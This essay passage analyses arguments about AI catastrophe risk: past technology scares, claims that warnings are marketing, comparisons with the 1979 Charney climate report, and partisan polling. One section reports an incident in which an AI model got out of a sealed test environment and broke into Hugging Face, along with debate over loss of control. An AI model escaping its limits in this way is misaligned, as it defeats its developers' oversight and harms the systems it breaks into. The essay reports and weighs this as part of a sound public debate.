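James A. Lewis makes a version of this argument in his CSIS essay. His examples include the "age of famine" that the *New Republic* announced in 1964, claims in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and peak oil. These examples support the first premise less well than they seem to, because hunger, overpopulation and oil shortages are not dangers that a new technology creates. The fear that machines will cause mass unemployment, which he traces back to the early nineteenth century, is a better example. Apart from AI, nuclear weapons are the only technology in his essay that people expected to destroy civilisation, and Lewis thinks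 people were right to fear them. He considers them the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

Lewis is more interested in why people believe such warnings. He suggests that nuclear war gave them a template for disasters caused by science, and that frightening stories win larger audiences. Both claims may well be true, but they can't show that a particular warning is false. Nuclear war inspired *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*, yet Lewis still thinks the danger was real.

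Other writers call the reaction to AI a "technopanic", meaning an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) lists signs of one, such as quasi-religious language, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls with no mention of their downsides. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that the label doesn't make the technology harmless. It is reasonable to criticise an article for showing these signs, but they are weak evidence about the danger itself, since people would also call for sweeping controls if the danger were real. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that existential risk gets most of the attention. That may be true of the headlines of spring 2023, but in the count of news from 2022 to 2024, only about 7 per cent of articles on AI harms mentioned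 it.

The argument works best as a rule for people who can't judge the technical claims. Because frightening stories attract attention, we would hear many alarms whether or not the dangers were real. Someone who can't otherwise tell real dangers from false ones can sensibly start from how often such alarms have come true. That rate is hard to find. Mazur judged 18 of 31 warnings true, but the list had been compiled by someone else for another purpose.

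Most people who argue that AI risk is another scare cite examples of false alarms instead of a rate, and an example picked to fit is almost worthless as evidence. If only 30 per cent of past alarms were false, someone who looked through 20 of them would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding a false one (1 − 0.7²⁰). If 90 per cent were false, they would be practically certain to find one, so finding one hardly helps us tell whether the rate is 30 or 90 per cent. An alarm drawn at random would be much better evidence, because it would be three times as likely to be false at the higher rate as at the lower.

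People who fear AI make the same mistake in reverse when they recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story shows that a great scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible or dangerous.

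### Which cases to compare

The second premise treats very different fears as one kind. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but nobody seems to have argued seriously that railways would end humanity. The people who knew a technology best did not always share the fear either. A dataset of past alarms that recorded whether they did would be useful, but nobody appears to have compiled one. A few cases show why it would matter:

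| Fear | Did the people closest to the technology share it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Trains cause madness** | Some doctors believed it, but they did not build trains | False |
| **The Large Hadron Collider will destroy the Earth (2008)** | No, physicists checked and rejected it | Nothing happened |
| **Grey goo** | Drexler, who proposed the machines, did; most specialists were sceptical | Nobody has built the machines |
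| **Recombinant DNA causes epidemics** | Yes, biologists in the field raised it | No sign of them |
| **Nuclear war** | Yes, many of the bomb's physicists did | Real danger, no such war so far |
| **AI catastrophe** | Some leading researchers do, others reject it | Unknown |

A sceptic who chose the first three cases would find that none of the fears came true. Someone who chose only fears shared by the people developing the technology would have two cases: recombinant DNA, which was a false alarm, and nuclear war, which was a real danger. Two cases are far too few to give a rate, but here too the answer depends largely on the choice of cases.

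Grey goo is the closest parallel to AI risk that sceptics can cite. Grey goo warnings describe machines that copy themselves, and AI warnings describe AI that improves itself. Both involve a self-reinforcing process, and both predict the end of human life. Technically trained people spread both warnings, and nobody had shown that anyone could build the machines in the grey goo scenario.

Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) warns against "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals" in arguments about superintelligence, because the feared outcome requires AI to surpass humans at everything and then to turn on them or escape their control. But the number of steps alone doesn't determine how likely the outcome is, so people have to argue about the probability of each step. If a catastrophe needed five steps and each had a 20 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the total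 probability would be 0.03 per cent. At 60 per cent each it would be 8 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it would be 59 per cent.

Some of those steps look much better supported for AI than they ever did for grey goo. Drexler's machines existed only on paper, while companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI systems that already work and are improving quickly. Some of these systems can break into another company's computers, which is hard to reconcile with Salon's description of them as souped-up versions of a phone's predictive text. Most experts doubted that self-copying nanomachines were possible, whereas many AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously. The last steps still resemble those for grey goo, because nobody has shown that a more capable system would escape human control and stay outside it.

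A narrower version of the past-panics argument uses AI's own history. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model from general release as too dangerous, then released it later. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the only result was more curiosity about what the company was building. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause on more powerful systems, but the companies carried on and no catastrophe followed.

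GPT-2 is a fair example of excessive caution. The letter is a weaker example, because people who ask for a precaution haven't predicted a disaster by a given date. But the sceptics are right that dates matter, because a warning without one can never be proved wrong, so the people who give it can't build a record that others could check.

### The argument from interest

Other critics ask who gains from the fear:

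1. AI companies benefit when people believe that AI could destroy humanity.
2. Many of the warnings come from people who work at those companies.
3. So the warnings are weak evidence of danger.

People can profit from fear of a real danger, as fire-alarm salesmen do. Some people conclude that AI poses no danger because others profit from fear of it, but that doesn't follow.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of the argument that warnings about AI help to sell it, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risk may be real and that the people warning of it may not mean to sell anything. But investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful, and no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. When he wrote in October, OpenAI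 and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also argues that such alarm can work as salesmanship, though he thinks Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith.

The companies might also gain by drawing attention away from harm their products already do. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future disasters, whereas cigarette executives, at a meeting in December 1953, decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He says that European officials used to mean proven harms when they spoke of AI risks. Then in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European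 Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

That order of events fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but a politician who feared that Europe would fall behind in AI might have acted the same way. He has no direct evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not find that readers were distracted in this way, but his complaint is mostly about lawmakers.

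### Does fear sell?

Companies rarely advertise that their products could kill people. Kayser-Bril himself points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, and he takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a sign that talk of catastrophe is usually bad for business. DuPont dismissed the ozone theory when its product was under suspicion. Thomas Edison did warn the public about electricity in the 1880s, but he was warning them about his rival's alternating current, not his own direct current.

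Serazio's own research also complicates the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with products that organise book clubs or help to write a child's fan letter. Companies control every word of a commercial, so these themes reflect how they want to present AI. He could answer that commercials are for customers, while warnings are meant to impress investors. The difference between these audiences also limits what can be concluded from Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, which cites an NBC poll from March in which 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If executives' warnings contributed to that result, they reduced goodwill towards the industry, but they may still have attracted capital.

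Many of the people who warn about AI have no obvious stake in the companies building it. Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, according to Prospect. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, yet the median estimate was 10 per cent. People who give warnings may still have something to gain, since a former employee may own shares and a public warning can bring book sales, funding or fame.

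Financial interest can also keep people quiet, because employees who depend on a company for their salary and shares have reason not to call its product a threat to humanity. If Coxon was right that some executives were more frightened in private than in public, the public has heard too little from insiders about their fears.

Some kinds of evidence would help to separate marketing from sincere concern:

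| Evidence | If the warnings are mainly marketing | If the concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal messages** | People worry less in private than in public | They worry as much or more in private |
| **Researchers with and without shares in AI companies** | Shareholders warn more | Shareholders warn about as much, or less |
| **Timing** | Warnings cluster before share sales and votes on regulation | Warnings follow incidents and new test results |
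| **Costly choices** | Companies refuse rules and delays that would cost them money | Companies accept some of them |

The last kind is the easiest to observe, but it can be ambiguous. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a few vetted companies because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company, and OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. Anthropic gave up some sales but gained a lot of publicity. Internal messages would be better evidence. The oil industry's 1998 plan to recruit sceptical scientists was so damaging because it recorded the planners' aims in a document they did not expect the public to read.

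Proving that the warnings are sincere would not show that they are right. If we ignored everything people at AI companies say, we would still have to assess the test results, the incidents and outsiders' opinions.

### The argument from expert concern

The case for taking the warnings seriously often rests on a comparison with climate science:

1. Climate experts warned that humans would warm the planet, and they were right.
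2. Many AI experts warn of a catastrophe.
3. So the warning about AI is probably right.

Senator Bernie Sanders put this argument bluntly when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that anyone who did not listen to the experts would have to be a "moron". Ball objects that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. He adds that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, makes claims about AI consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists. The second premise is also weaker than the first, because AI researchers agree that the danger deserves study but not that a catastrophe is likely.

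Expert agreement is good evidence when the experts reached their views independently, share data that others can test, and use methods that have made correct predictions before. Climate science in 1979 is a fairer comparison for AI than climate science today, because the field was also young then and was warning of something that had not clearly happened yet.

In 1979, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the forecasts of warming. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, calls their report the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to carbon dioxide. James Hansen, whose model was among those the panel examined, thinks the report's success owed much to Charney's decision to narrow the task. According to Hansen's draft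 account (2024), Charney asked how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, so nobody had to predict how much coal people would burn. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5°C. In the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the panel estimated about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

AI has no single quantity like climate sensitivity. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked panellists for the chance of catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress, which separates how fast AI will advance from how dangerous it would be. But its panellists relied on judgement, whereas Charney's panel could examine calculations.

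### Independent judgement

Experts who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be worth far fewer independent opinions. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ*, and each person is equally reliable, then:

effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In 2024, 1,489 AI researchers answered the extinction questions. If the correlation between their answers were only 0.1, together they would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent people. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but the example shows why a large survey can be weaker evidence than it looks.

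The organisers of the 1979 study sought outsiders. A text from the time, quoted by the history site All Our Yesterdays, says that the members had "little previous involvement" in carbon dioxide studies. The panel looked for reasons why the warming might not happen, including known effects that could reduce it, such as an increase in low cloud. It reported that it could find nothing overlooked that would make the warming negligible. The panel ended up agreeing with the specialists, although its members had no stake in the forecast.

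The closest equivalent for AI, a 2022 forecasting tournament, had a different result. Superforecasters, who were well-informed outsiders, exchanged arguments with AI experts, but most weren't persuaded and they still saw a much lower risk of extinction than the experts did. This is evidence against treating concern about AI as equal to climate scientists' agreement in 1979. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

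### Shared and tested data

Charney's panel had measurements that any competent laboratory could check. Carbon dioxide had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. The models estimated the warming from that rise, and none of them predicted that it would be negligible.

AI researchers have good measurements of what systems can do. Mythos found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and the length of the tasks that leading systems can complete keeps growing. But researchers have no accepted way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a system's abilities, whereas climate scientists had models for the equivalent step.

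People disagree about what the July break-in at Hugging Face shows about AI risk. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the break-in, and Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all the evidence he had. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who sees the break-in as a failure of ordinary security. She points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

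Mitchell's facts also support some of the concern. The model got out of an environment that its developers had meant to seal, and an off switch is useful only if somebody notices that it is needed. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can go beyond the limits set for them without their developers noticing, but it is not evidence that a system would resist being switched off, which most accounts of a permanent loss of control require. Outside scientists also can't repeat a company's internal test the way they could measure carbon dioxide, and OpenAI commissioned the independent report on the break-in.

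### A record of prediction

Climate science did not have much of a forecasting record in 1979 either. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* says that temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definitive trend, and that scientists had not widely checked the models against observations. Anyone who insisted on a record of successful forecasts would have rejected the Charney panel's estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. That estimate relied mainly on the models, and it has held up very well. In 2020 an international team put the likely warming at 2.6 to 3.9°C, according to the University of Illinois (2020). The team combined three independent lines of evidence: the physics of the atmosphere, measured changes in temperature and heat since before industrialisation, and the geological record.

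Warnings about AI can therefore be credible without a record of successful predictions, but they need other support. In 1979, well-tested physics supported the warnings about climate. Researchers have no comparable theory of how very capable AI systems will behave, and they have often predicted slower progress than occurred. Both problems should lower confidence in every long-range forecast about AI, including the reassuring ones.

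One part of the 1979 report does apply to AI. The panel thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might see no clear sign of it until a large change was unavoidable. According to the foreword, a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". People who fear AI make much the same argument. The panel could name the cause of the delay and estimate its length from how fast seawater mixes. Nobody can do this for AI. But when harm could arrive late and be hard to reverse, its absence so far is weak evidence of safety.

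The lack of expert agreement about AI risk is also not reassuring. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists could explain why it would not destroy the Earth, and other physicists checked their reasoning. AI researchers who think catastrophe is very unlikely have not produced a safety case that their worried colleagues accept.

### The warning from climate politics

Some people who worry about AI take a different lesson from climate change:

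1. As scientists came to agree about warming, American opinion on it divided by party.
2. Opinion on AI could divide in the same way.
3. So even if experts came to agree that AI was dangerous, much of the public might not believe them.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay for people in AI safety, makes this argument and advises them not to overstate their certainty or talk down to their audience. It relies on *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013), which compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party affiliation had become an increasingly important predictor of environmental concern. The division was especially clear on global warming, where it seemed to appear only as people learned more about the subject and found out where political leaders stood.

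Other studies support the idea that people took their cue from politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news conservatives absorbed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. He concluded that political leaders' rhetoric explained much of the doubt about climate change but none of the doubt about evolution. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders. If so, warnings from prominent Democrats may make Republicans less likely to believe in a danger.

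### Is AI opinion dividing by party?

In the United States it has begun to. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party, including people who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
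| **2023** | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| **2024** | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| **2025** | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| **2026** | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, who used to be the more concerned party, but the 7-point gap is only half the size of the one in 2021. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

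Pew's latest survey dates from June, before the surge of news in September. By mid-September President Trump was calling the idea of an AI apocalypse a "hoax", according to Salon. That remark probably came too late to explain Pew's figures, though his earlier support for fast development may have contributed. An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found a wider partisan gap on extinction. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

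The parties had looked closer a year and a half earlier. In April 2025, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The two questions differ too much to give an exact measure of the change. In the same poll, 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans supported strict regulation. Party had no significant effect on support once the researchers adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics, but ideology is a large part of what separates the parties, so adjusting for it could hide a division.

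Politicians have divided less by party on AI than they did on climate. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, which 17 Republican governors had also opposed. Sanders shared a platform with Steve Bannon in September. Voters in both parties also still agree on some aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties, however, wanted the government to keep AI under human control. If the research on climate opinion applies to AI, the division will grow if Republican leaders unite behind Trump's view, and may stay modest if they remain split.

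A party division over AI could affect how people respond to evidence about its dangers, though the division would not itself show whether AI is dangerous. Climate scientists had largely agreed that warming was coming before American voters divided over it. Voters have started to divide over AI while researchers still disagree, so many conservatives may reject strong evidence of danger if it appears, and many liberals may reject strong evidence of safety.
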